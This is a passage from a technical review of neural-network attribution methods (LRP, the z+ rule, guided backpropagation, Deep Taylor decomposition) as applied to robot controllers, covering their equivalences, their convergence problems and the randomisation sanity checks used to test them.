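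An engineer who reports both methods for a ReLU controller therefore reports the same result twice. Comparing them is still useful for checking software, because any difference must come from a programming error, a different treatment of the bias or a large ε. With a nonzero ε, each unit multiplies the signal by z/(z + ε), which shrinks the signal most at weakly active units. In the three-input controller, ε = 1 changes the scores for q, v and p from −3, 5 and 1 to about −1.69, 2.5 and 0.9, and the image share rises from 11% to 18%.

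We can write the z+ rule in the same form. For non-negative inputs,

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁺ · (aⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ⁺) · mⱼ.

Compared with gradient × input, the rule removes the negative weights and multiplies each unit's signal by the fraction of its positive input that remains after inhibition. In the three-input controller, that fraction is 2/5 for h₂ and 3/6 for the torque, so v scores 5 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1, as before. Guided backpropagation also starts from the gradient and adds a mask. The important difference between methods is therefore whether they filter, rather than whether they are described in terms of relevance or gradients.

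Ancona and colleagues also proved that gradient × input, the epsilon rule and occlusion give the same attributions if the model is linear. They saw this agreement in a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It could also occur in Kim and Choi's controllers, because guided policy search trains the network to copy simple controllers whose torques are linear in the robot's state. If the network is nearly linear along each training path, agreement between these unfiltered methods is weak evidence of how they would behave on a more complicated controller. The z+ rule can differ from them even on a linear model, because it drops negative contributions.

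### Tanh, ELU and other activation functions

The equivalence depends on the ReLU, but many networks use other activation functions. Tanh maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1, and sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. ELU leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum z into eᶻ − 1, which levels off at −1. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. The table compares the factor that each method applies at one unit.

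| Activation | Sum z | Output | Derivative, used by gradient × input | Output ÷ sum, used by LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| ELU | −1 | −0.63 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| ELU | −3 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 70 |

At a sum of 2, a tanh unit barely responds to changes in its inputs, so gradient × input passes very little back through it. LRP passes back about seven times as much. Ancona and colleagues explain that the LRP factor for tanh is the unit's average derivative between zero and its present sum. LRP is therefore conceptually closer to occlusion. The same holds for ELU, because its output at zero is also zero. On a controller with tanh or ELU units, LRP and gradient × input are different methods and may rank the sensors differently.

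Sigmoid and softplus units have a nonzero output when their input sum is zero, so the ratio of output to sum becomes very large when the sum is close to zero. A single unit in that range can then dominate the attribution. Ancona and colleagues tested the methods on networks that recognise handwritten digits, using ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus units, but not ELU. They deleted random groups of pixels and checked how well the sum of the deleted pixels' scores predicted the change in the output. The epsilon rule failed this test with sigmoid and softplus.

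The filtered methods rely on assumptions that can fail when a network doesn't use ReLU. Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that hidden activations are never negative and that an active unit's output falls linearly to zero. Tanh breaks both assumptions, and ELU breaks the first because its outputs can be negative. Guided backpropagation relies on a clear distinction between active and inactive units, but a tanh unit with a negative summed input is as active as one with a positive summed input. Ancona and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their comparison because it is designed for ReLU networks.

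The filter's result can depend on an arbitrary choice of signs. Suppose a torque receives tanh(5v − 3p), with v = p = 1. The unit's positive contribution comes from v, so the z+ rule gives v all of the unit's relevance. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the signs of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and the torque then receives −tanh(−5v + 3p). This is the same function, and training could produce either version by chance. But the positive contribution to the unit now comes from p, so the z+ rule gives p all of the relevance. Guided backpropagation keeps the unit in the first version and blocks it in the second.

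We could repair this for the z+ rule by keeping only the contributions that have the same sign as the unit's sum, much as Kim and Choi do for negative torques. Guided backpropagation has no equally simple repair. An engineer should therefore check the controller's activation function before using a filtered method.

### How a filter pulls the scores towards the input

The filters apply to a ReLU controller. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains how they affect the scores that guided backpropagation produces on an untrained network.

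In a network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation provably gives scores that approximately reproduce the input picture, apart from its overall brightness, whichever output we explain. The proof applies to a network that scans the picture with N filters, applies a ReLU, and combines the results into several outputs, with every weight drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. On the same network, the plain gradient gives random noise, and so does the deconvnet unless the network has max-pooling.

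The reason is geometric, and it is easiest to see without the scanning. Let x be the list of inputs, wⱼ the list of weights into unit j, and vⱼ the unit's outgoing weight. Guided backpropagation gives

Σⱼ vⱼ⁺ · [wⱼ·x > 0] · wⱼ.

We can picture x and each wⱼ as arrows. A unit is on only if its arrow lies within 90° of x. The remaining arrows still point in many directions, but each is as likely to lean to the left of x as to the right. When we sum them, the sideways parts tend to cancel, while the parts along x are all positive and add up. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, the expected sum has length Nc²/(2π) and points exactly along x.

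The gradient uses vⱼ instead of vⱼ⁺. Half of the outgoing weights are negative, so the components along x cancel as well. Guided backpropagation produces a recognisable image because its backward mask prevents this second cancellation.

#### How many units it takes

The sideways parts cancel only if there are enough units. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters has to grow in proportion to the number of input values per filter. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 input values, and at most about a thousand such filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. Units connected to the whole picture have far more input values, so many more of them would be needed. The small size of image filters is therefore an important part of the effect.

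Their experiments on a photograph of a tabby cat support this. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat with 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels, but noise with 4,096 random units that were each connected to the whole picture. They then shrank the picture to 64 × 64 pixels and raised the number of fully connected units to 70,000, but the result was still worse than with 64 filters.

For a fully connected layer with p inputs and N units, the same random-weight assumptions give an estimate of how closely the scores follow the input:

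cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π²p/N).

A cosine of 1 means the two lists of numbers are proportional, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the network with 4,096 units and 150,528 inputs, the cosine is 0.05, which fits the noise that Nie and colleagues saw.

A controller of the PR2's design for a seven-joint arm feeds 64 feature-point coordinates and 14 joint positions and velocities into a layer of 40 units, so the cosine is only about 0.22. Reaching 0.9 would take roughly 3,300 units. At this point in the network, guided backpropagation on random weights therefore gives mostly noise rather than a copy of the joint readings.

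#### Trained networks

Training changes the effect but doesn't remove it. The filters in the first layer of a trained classifier usually respond to edges, so patches without edges produce no signal and disappear from the heatmap. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. They studied VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and found that any two units in its first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of incoming weights. They argue that each unit therefore sends back nearly the same picture, so the heatmap depends little on which units a class uses.

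Their measurements agree. For each of 10,000 photographs, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the heatmaps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and VGG-16 then classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient's heatmap changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation's stayed almost the same.

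If a controller's image layers behave like this, the heatmaps for the shoulder torque and the wrist torque will look alike even when the two motors use different parts of the picture. An engineer can check by comparing the two heatmaps. Clear differences would rule out the worst case, but similar heatmaps don't prove that the method is at fault, since both motors may use the same features.

#### The same pull in the z+ rule

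The z+ rule also pulls the scores towards the input on a random network, and the calculation is shorter. (Another name for filtered methods such as these two is negative filtering rules.)

Take a unit j that receives many inputs through random weights centred on zero. With masked products, as in Kim and Choi's Equation 2, input i gets the share

(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₕ (xₕwₕⱼ)⁺.

The average of the numerator is proportional to |xᵢ|, the size of the reading. The denominator sums many such terms, so it is nearly the same for every unit. Reading i's share of a unit's relevance is therefore about |xᵢ| / Σₕ |xₕ|. Every unit divides its relevance in roughly these proportions, so the scores barely depend on which units the relevance reaches or which torque it came from. Sixt and colleagues proved a related result for deep networks, where the z+ rule's steps combine into a matrix of rank 1, so the pattern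 of scores stays the same and only its overall size changes.

All the z+ terms are positive, so the rule doesn't need thousands of units for sideways parts to cancel. A layer of 40 units comes reasonably close when we sum the scores by group.

Repeating the calculation for the other sensor-layer rules gives each method's default, the score an input tends to get before the controller has learned anything. The first two rows also require a wide layer.

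| Method | Default score of an input, up to a common factor |
|---|---|
| GBP | Its reading, xᵢ |
| GBP × input | The square of its reading, xᵢ² |
| z+ rule with masked products | The size of its reading, \|xᵢ\| |
| zB rule with limits −rᵢ and rᵢ | Half its range, rᵢ |
| w² rule | The same for every input |

GBP × input and the z+ rule thus have the same default ranking, from the largest reading to the smallest, and differ only in the shares. Suppose the 64 image coordinates all have size 1 and the 14 joint readings all have size 2. The default image share is then 64/92, or 70%, under the z+ rule and 64/120, or 53%, under GBP × input. If all the readings have size 1, both shares are 82%, because there are more image coordinates than joint readings. A reported image share of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the default for the same inputs.

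The default also changes as the arm moves, because under the z+ rule it follows the size of the readings. Even a random controller could therefore show the rising position share and falling velocity share that Kim and Choi report for their trained networks. This doesn't prove that their curves are defaults, but training isn't necessary to produce that shape.

#### Where a real controller departs from the theory

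These results apply to random weights, and a trained controller's scores can be higher or lower than the default. If training gives the elbow angle large weights of a consistent sign, its z+ score will exceed the default, as we would want from an attribution method. The theory also assumes that all weights have the same spread. A controller may learn large weights for velocities measured in small numbers, and then the size of the reading predicts the default poorly.

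Guided backpropagation is also harder to interpret when a controller combines camera images with joint readings. The image passes through filters that each cover a small patch, which helps the method recover the input, but the joint readings go directly into fully connected layers, which do not. The camera's heatmap may therefore look crisp while the joint scores are close to noise, so a crisp heatmap is no reason to trust the ratio between camera and joint scores.

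The spatial softmax breaks the theory in another way. Let U be the horizontal coordinate of a feature point, u the coordinate of one position in the picture, and s that position's softmax weight. The derivative of U with respect to the filter's response at that position is

s · (u − U).

This is positive to the right of the feature point and negative to its left. If the filter layer below has ReLU units, the backward mask of guided backpropagation removes the signal on whichever side it is negative. When the signal depends on both coordinates, the mask keeps only the positions on one side of a line through the point. A heatmap could then show half of a target block, even though the controller uses the whole block to locate it.

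### What the root points of Deep Taylor decomposition allow

Kim and Choi preferred the z+ rule for its theoretical basis. Guided backpropagation has no comparable derivation, so a sound Taylor argument would be a reason to side with the z+ rule when the two disagree. But Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf examined that argument in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and found that it doesn't single out the z+ rule or any other.

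The analysis starts from linear regions. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, and a linear region is a connected set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact inside the region, but outside it the gradient can be completely different and the error has no limit. A root point therefore has to lie in the same linear region as the input, or on the edge of that region.

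*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) proves that including higher-order terms in the Taylor decomposition leads to the same propagation rules, under the decomposition's own assumption about ReLU units. We should expect this, because a linear function has no higher-order terms. The paper nevertheless concludes that the Taylor argument is an unsuitable foundation for LRP.

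Smooth activation functions such as softplus would remove the boundaries between regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer's expansion then adds another order of derivatives. A five-layer network needs fifth-order derivatives, and nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

Sixt and Landgraf also proved that expanding the network one layer at a time doesn't enlarge the set of valid roots. At each layer, a root still has to lie within a linear region of the network above that layer. There are two cases for how to choose the root inside that region.

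#### Roots that stay fixed

Suppose that the root points don't move when the input moves slightly. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the whole layer-by-layer procedure then reduces to

Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x̃) + (∂τ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ),

where x̃ is the root point at the sensors. If x̃ is zero and has no relevance, this is gradient × input. Otherwise it is gradient × input measured from a different reference, like the encoder example in which the score was −3 × (r − r₀). Fixed roots are a sensible choice, since we would only have to find one root per region. But deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to give something steadier than the gradient, and with fixed roots it gives back the gradient.

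#### Roots that move with the input

The z+ rule avoids this result because its root points depend on the activations. Sixt and Landgraf show that the relevance passed down then depends on both the network and how the root points move. Since the theory hardly restricts that movement, it can justify any set of scores.

In the three-input controller, for example, the hidden units output 4, 2 and 3, and the torque is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ = 3. Suppose we want to give all three sensors the same score.

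1. **Choose a root for the torque.** Keep 60% of h₁, keep 80% of h₂ and raise h₃ by a third. The root is (2.4, 1.6, 4), where the torque is 2.4 + 1.6 − 4 = 0. All three values are possible outputs of ReLU units.

2. **Read off the hidden relevance.** The Taylor terms are 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 for h₁, 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 for h₂, and −(3 − 4) = 1 for h₃. They sum to 3, the torque.

3. **Let the root move.** If we use the same percentages for every input, these terms are always 0.4h₁, 0.2h₂ and h₃/3.

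4. **Expand again, with all sensors at zero as the root.** The term 0.4h₁ = 1.6p gives 1.6 to p. The term 0.2h₂ = v − 0.6p gives 1 to v and −0.6 to p. The term h₃/3 = q gives 1 to q.

Each sensor scores 1. No unit switches on or off on the way to either root, and the scores add up to the torque. But the joint position q gets a positive score even though it opposes the torque, and the scores are equal only because of the percentages used in the first step. We can get any three scores that sum to 3 by changing those percentages.

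The percentages are artificial, and a supporter of the z+ rule could argue that its root is more natural. Montavon and colleagues give reasons for preferring certain directions, such as keeping the root within the range of possible inputs. Sixt and Landgraf answer that these reasons don't lead to a unique root. They contrast this with the Shapley value, the only division that satisfies four stated axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no similar list of axioms for readers to accept or reject.

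#### Whether the usual roots are valid

Sixt and Landgraf tested a narrower defence of the standard rules, that they pick valid roots, on a small network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs and ten units per layer. They gave it random weights and, as the original theory requires, no positive biases, and drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1. They then calculated the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the actual input.

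Every rule tested sometimes failed, including the z+, w² and gamma rules. The gamma rule is a milder relative of the z+ rule that favours positive weights without deleting the negative ones. With γ set to 1, only 38.70% of its roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the root couldn't explain the output.

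If anything, the first figure makes the roots look valid more often than they are, because the test counts two points with the same gradient as valid even if they lie in separate regions. A result from one small random network can disprove the claim that the roots are always valid, but it can't show how often they fail in a trained controller. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

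The shortcut for deep networks, which treats the factor cⱼ in Rⱼ = aⱼ · cⱼ as constant, has a related weakness. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this assumption can be correct only if the root stays in the same region. The derivation holds the factor fixed along the path to the root, but it changes even in the three-input controller. Under the z+ rule, c for h₂ is τ/(h₁ + h₂), which starts at 3/6 = 0.5. We reach the root for h₂ by lowering v from 1 to 0.6. There the torque is 1, h₁ is still 4 and h₂ is 0, so c is 0.25.

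The z+ rule may still give good rankings, because a rule can work well without a good derivation. It also still conserves relevance in the way its formula guarantees. But a derivation from a Taylor expansion is not a reason to trust it over gradient × input, which also follows from a Taylor expansion.

#### Responses and mixed rules

Supporters of LRP have defended the z+ rule with experiments. The CLEVR-XAI study compared heatmaps with the known positions of objects in artificial scenes and found that the rule highlighted the right objects particularly well. The study also suggested that the insensitivity reported by Sixt and colleagues might become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

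Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment to check. They trained a network that answered questions about the scenes with 93.47% accuracy, then compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap looked the same when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", but it changed considerably when they changed the question. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so a new question changes which units are active, and this changes the heatmap that the z+ rule produces. A heatmap can therefore highlight the correct object without containing any information about why the network gave one answer rather than another.

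A controller such as the PR2's receives joint readings at a similar place, after the image filters, so moving the arm might shift a z+ heatmap even if choosing a different torque to explain does not. This is an inference from one question-answering network, but it is easy to test on a controller.

LRP's developers have also changed their advice. Later work uses different rules in different layers, for example the z+ rule in the filter layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers, instead of the z+ rule in every layer after the first. According to Sixt and Landgraf, heatmaps from this combination do change with the class but remain insensitive to the later filter layers.

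In a controller with ReLU units, the image features and joint readings meet in the fully connected layers, where the mixture uses the basic rule, which is the same as gradient × input. If we add up the image's relevance at the feature points, the split between camera and joints therefore exactly matches the gradient × input split. The z+ rule affects only where the camera's share falls within the picture.

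## Experiments that randomise the network

Replacing a controller's trained weights with random numbers stops it from working, so an explanation of its torques should change too. In a randomisation test, researchers compute an attribution for the trained network, randomise some of its weights, and compute the attribution again for the same input. Most versions randomise the output layer first, then one more layer at a time back towards the input. If a method's scores stay the same, they can't explain what the randomised layers had learned.

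Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages, and also tested small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. To compare heatmaps, they used the rank correlation of the scores and two measures of visual similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch, and the other measure compares the directions of their edges.

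The plain gradient changed as the randomisation proceeded, but the guided-backpropagation heatmaps did not change at any stage. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the experiment's code that had kept these heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own run, the heatmaps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, so the main finding holds for the later layers but not for the whole network.

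The result for gradient × input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs. After several stages of randomisation, the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird and the rank correlation of the absolute scores was still high, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which keeps the image visible even when the gradient is noise. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The signed comparison is more informative for a robot, because the signs of its torques matter. Relevance shares computed from absolute values discard the sign, which is the part of the score that changed most under randomisation.

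Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed somewhat, but still showed positive relevance across most of each digit. A controller could be tested similarly by training it on recorded movements with the torques shuffled.

### Which methods ignored the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested Deep Taylor decomposition and the alpha-beta rule, which the 2018 experiments did not include, along with several related methods. They used three image classifiers: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, trained on tiny photographs. All the results come from 200 validation images.

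Guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 all failed. The deconvnet, PatternAttribution and two other methods that modify the gradient computation also failed. DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It compares each unit's output with its output for a reference input, and passes these differences back through the network. The basic LRP rule did not fail either, but on these networks it is the same as gradient × input.

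Three experiments support this division:

- **Randomising the weights.** With the failing methods, the SSIM between the old and new heatmaps stayed close to 1 even after some of the filter layers were random. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of every score in a Deep Taylor heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity.
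- **Explaining a different output.** They explained the correct class and then a randomly chosen one, without changing the network. The SSIM was again very close to 1 for the failing methods, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one photograph with a cat and a dog, the z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.
- **Starting from random relevance.** They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different lists of random numbers and passed both back through the trained network. Under the failing methods, the two results ended up nearly proportional to each other, with a cosine of at least 0.99 in most cases.

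Changing α and β helped only partly. LRP still failed with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, the results stayed further apart on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy.

Two of the three methods that Kim and Choi compared are therefore known to ignore later layers in image classifiers. Sixt and colleagues left out the third, relative attributing propagation (RAP). RAP also divides relevance into non-negative fractions in its hidden layers, so it may well behave like the z+ rule, but this is a guess.

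### Why the z+ rule forgets where relevance came from

At each layer, the z+ rule multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix of fractions. Each column contains the fractions of one unit's relevance that go to its inputs. Passing relevance back through several layers is the same as multiplying by the product of their matrices.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as the number of factors grows. The columns of such a matrix are all proportional. The inputs then receive relevance in the same proportions whichever unit it starts from, and the later layers can change only the overall scale.

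The proof treats each column as an arrow. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the arrows with weighted sums of the old ones. Since no weight is negative, each new arrow lies between the old ones, so the widest angle between two arrows never grows. The angle shrinks to zero if the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if the units they represent share no inputs.

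Suppose two joints, A and B, share layers of two units each, and every layer has the matrix with rows [0.6 0.4] and [0.4 0.6]. All of joint A's relevance starts on one unit and all of joint B's on the other. The table compares this case with one where the matrix is more selective, with rows [0.9 0.1] and [0.1 0.9].

| Layers | First input's share for A and B, mixed matrix | Cosine | First input's share for A and B, selective matrix | Cosine |
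|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 40% | 0.923 | 90% and 10% | 0.220 |
| 2 | 52% and 48% | 0.997 | 82% and 18% | 0.419 |
| 3 | 50.4% and 49.6% | 0.9999 | 75.6% and 24.4% | 0.585 |

With the mixed matrix, each layer removes four fifths of the remaining difference between the joints, so after three layers their rankings are practically the same. With the selective matrix, each layer removes only one fifth. How far the rankings converge therefore depends on how much the units' inputs overlap, as well as on the number of layers.

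Negative fractions can prevent convergence. Under the basic LRP rule, the matrix could be [1.5 −0.5; −0.5 1.5], whose columns also sum to 1. The first input's share is 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B after one layer, 2.5 and −1.5 after two, and 4.5 and −3.5 after three. The difference doubles at each layer, so the scores for the two joints stay distinct but become large and unstable.

DeepLIFT avoids convergence in a similar way. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate lists, but the lists can affect each other when they pass through a layer's weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

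The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which sets some signals to zero depending on their sign and so isn't equivalent to multiplying by a fixed matrix. Guided backpropagation's scores don't depend on later layers because this filtering makes them resemble the input.

### What this would mean for a robot arm

These experiments used image classifiers, so applying their results to a motor controller is an inference. The last layer of a controller such as the PR2's separates the joints much as a classifier's last layer separates classes, because the seven torques share every hidden layer and differ only in their final weights. If the z+ rule converged on such a controller, it would rank the sensors almost identically for the shoulder and the wrist. The image could then receive a large share of the relevance for a wrist torque that hardly depended on the camera, because other joints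 did depend on it.

It would also make Kim and Choi's weighting of the torques nearly irrelevant, since merging seven similar rankings gives much the same result with any weights. They report only the merged shares, so their charts can't show whether this happened.

The main reason for doubt is that controllers have few layers. In the PR2 design, the final weights determine where a torque's relevance starts, and only two matrices lie between that layer and the joint readings. The three-input controller worked by hand has only one such matrix. In that controller, h₁ passes all its relevance to p, h₂ to v and h₃ to q, so the columns are at right angles and the theorem doesn't apply. If we change its output weights from 1, 1 and −1 to −0.5, 2 and 1, the z+ scores for q, v and p change from 0, 1 and 2 to about 2.1, 2.9 and 0, so the z+ rule passes the randomisation test on this controller.

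However, units in a fully connected layer share all their inputs, so two matrices may be enough to make the z+ scores for different joints very similar. For a controller with 78 readings of equal size, two layers of 40 units and random weights, a rough calculation gives a cosine of about 0.95 between the z+ scores of two joints. Gradient × input would give an average cosine of about zero, because the joints' final weights are unrelated. Wider layers would bring the z+ cosine closer to 1, while training could raise or lower it.

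The closest trained example to the PR2 network is Sixt and colleagues' small classifier, which also has six layers with weights. Its median cosine for the z+ rule was above 0.999999. They also multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16 and found that strictly positive matrices converged to the limit of computer precision after seven steps. Fully connected layers converge faster than filter layers because each filter covers only a small part of the picture.

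An engineer can check for convergence without randomising anything by computing the sensor shares separately for each joint. If gradient × input gives clearly different shares for the shoulder and the wrist but the z+ rule doesn't, convergence is the likely reason. Similar shares alone don't prove a fault, just as similar heatmaps for two motors don't.

Kim and Choi's moving-target experiment doesn't rule out convergence. The shares changed when the target moved, but a new image also changes the activations, and therefore the fractions in every matrix. The theorem is about changing the explained output while keeping the input the same.

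### Subtracting the other outputs

Jindong Gu, Yinchong Yang and Volker Tresp proposed contrastive LRP in 2018 to restore the differences between heatmaps for different outputs. The method computes one z+ heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, scales each to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative results to zero.

In the example with the mixed matrix, joint A's shares after three layers are 50.4% and 49.6%, and joint B's are 49.6% and 50.4%. Subtracting B's shares from A's leaves 0.8 percentage points for the first input and nothing for the second, which correctly identifies the input that matters more to A than to B. But after one layer, the first input would have had 20 points, so rescaling the scores to 100% makes a tiny difference look the same as a large one. Rescaling also magnifies small numerical errors by the same factor.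 Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction doesn't solve the underlying problem, since both heatmaps have already converged.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applies a related idea to gradient × input by making the classes compete for each pixel. On VGG-19, gradient × input still showed a bird's outline whichever layer the experimenters randomised. With the competition, the outline disappeared when they randomised any layer.

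Contrastive attribution looks for evidence that favours one output over the rest. This suits a classifier, which chooses between classes, better than a robot arm, whose joints work together. A camera feature that guides all seven joints equally would get a contrastive score of zero for each. Contrastive scores could help explain why the wrist behaves differently from the shoulder, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether the robot needs a camera.

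### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a good explanation should often stay partly the same when the network is randomised. Several of them helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the question, but readers can check their arguments independently.

If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the picture, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it. An accurate method should therefore score that part as irrelevant before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose ten units output 5 each, ten others output 1 each, and all twenty feed a unit above through random weights. If the strong units' total contribution is positive, the weak units' total is at least as large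 only about 6% of the time. Inputs that drive the strong units will therefore usually keep high scores.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a completely different explanation would have overstated how much the network had changed.

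The similarity measures are also flawed because they give noisy heatmaps better results. Binder and colleagues proved that unrelated random heatmaps get a very low SSIM, which counts as a good result on this test, so a method that returned random numbers would do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain part of their advantage over guided backpropagation.

The rankings also conflict with those from occlusion. In a 2022 preprint, Binder, Weber and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the predicted score fell. On three ImageNet classifiers, with results averaged over 1,000 pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether an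 explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

This is a good argument against the rankings, but it doesn't explain the convergence of the z+ rule. When Sixt and colleagues started from random relevance, they kept the trained weights and didn't use SSIM. The strongly active units were the same for every method, yet the two results differed under the basic LRP rule and were nearly identical under the z+ rule.

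The occlusion results are compatible with convergence too. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a heatmap that highlights the object will score well even if it looks the same for every class. The same could happen with a robot if all the joints depend on one target. Blurring the target would disturb every torque, so the method would score well even if it produced the same heatmap for every joint.

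The dispute over the CLEVR-XAI study concerns a similar problem. Its heatmaps highlighted the right objects, but in the later reproduction they did not change when the answer changed. Sixt and Landgraf warn in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that retraining only the final layers to report spheres instead of cubes would not show in the heatmap.

The choice of task can also affect the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), by Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, uses pictures containing more than one object and compares networks trained to recognise different ones. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that each network used, and both gave clearly different heatmaps for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld therefore see no reason in this test to prefer either method. But their networks differed in every layer, including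 the early filters, so the result doesn't show that guided backpropagation responds when only the later layers change.

Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of random weights matters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the randomisation technique, whereas Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with normally and uniformly distributed weights.

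### Revised tests since 2024

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging each attribution over about 50 slightly altered copies of the input. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that strongly active units aren't preserved. The efficient version measures how much the entropy of the attribution scores rises once the whole network is random, rather than comparing heatmaps directly. Entropy is higher when the scores spread evenly over many values.

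The revisions changed the rankings considerably. Averaging away the noise made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation or the z+ rule. In the efficient test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues also rated each test on whether its results stay stable under small disturbances and respond to large ones, with 1 as a perfect rating. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the revisions between 0.53 and 0.74. The revised tests are somewhat more reliable, but none is reliable enough to settle which method is best.

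The results of every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passed if any change counts as a pass. This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because randomising the early layers changes the fractions that the z+ rule uses there, and therefore its scores. A method can pass when the whole network is randomised and still ignore the last layer. To find out whether a method distinguishes the joints of an arm, an engineer would have to randomise only the torque layer.

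Recent work still uses both kinds of test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the scores from SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised every layer in the final comparison and left out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

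Cosine similarity, like SSIM, can be misleading. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical image classifier, one type of heatmap still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation. But the rank correlation between their patches had become negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. The cosine was high because the scores were smooth and never negative. Scores from the z+ rule are never negative either, so a cosine of 0.95 between two joints doesn't prove that their rankings match. An engineer should also compare the order of the sensors and each group's share.

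## Experiments that remove or change a controller's inputs

Besides randomising the network, an engineer can check the attribution scores against the robot's behaviour. If a method ranks the camera first and the joint velocities last, removing the camera should disrupt the movement more than removing the velocities. Researchers have run such experiments on several controllers, but with integrated gradients, attention-based relevance and Shapley values instead of the three methods that Kim and Choi compared. The interpretation of the results depends on whether the researchers retrained the controller after removing an input, and on what they replaced the input with.

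### Retraining a quadruped on its top-ranked sensors

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) investigated which sensors a four-legged robot needs. They trained controllers for a simulated A1 robot to trot, bound and get up after a fall. Each controller received 64 sensor readings in nine groups. Joint positions, joint velocities, joint torques and foot positions had 12 readings each, and foot contact had four. The body's position, linear velocity and angular velocity and the direction of gravity had three each. Two layers of 256 ReLU units turned these readings into target angles for the 12 joints.

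To rank the groups, they used **integrated gradients**, with the average taken along the straight line from a reference input x̃ to the actual input x:

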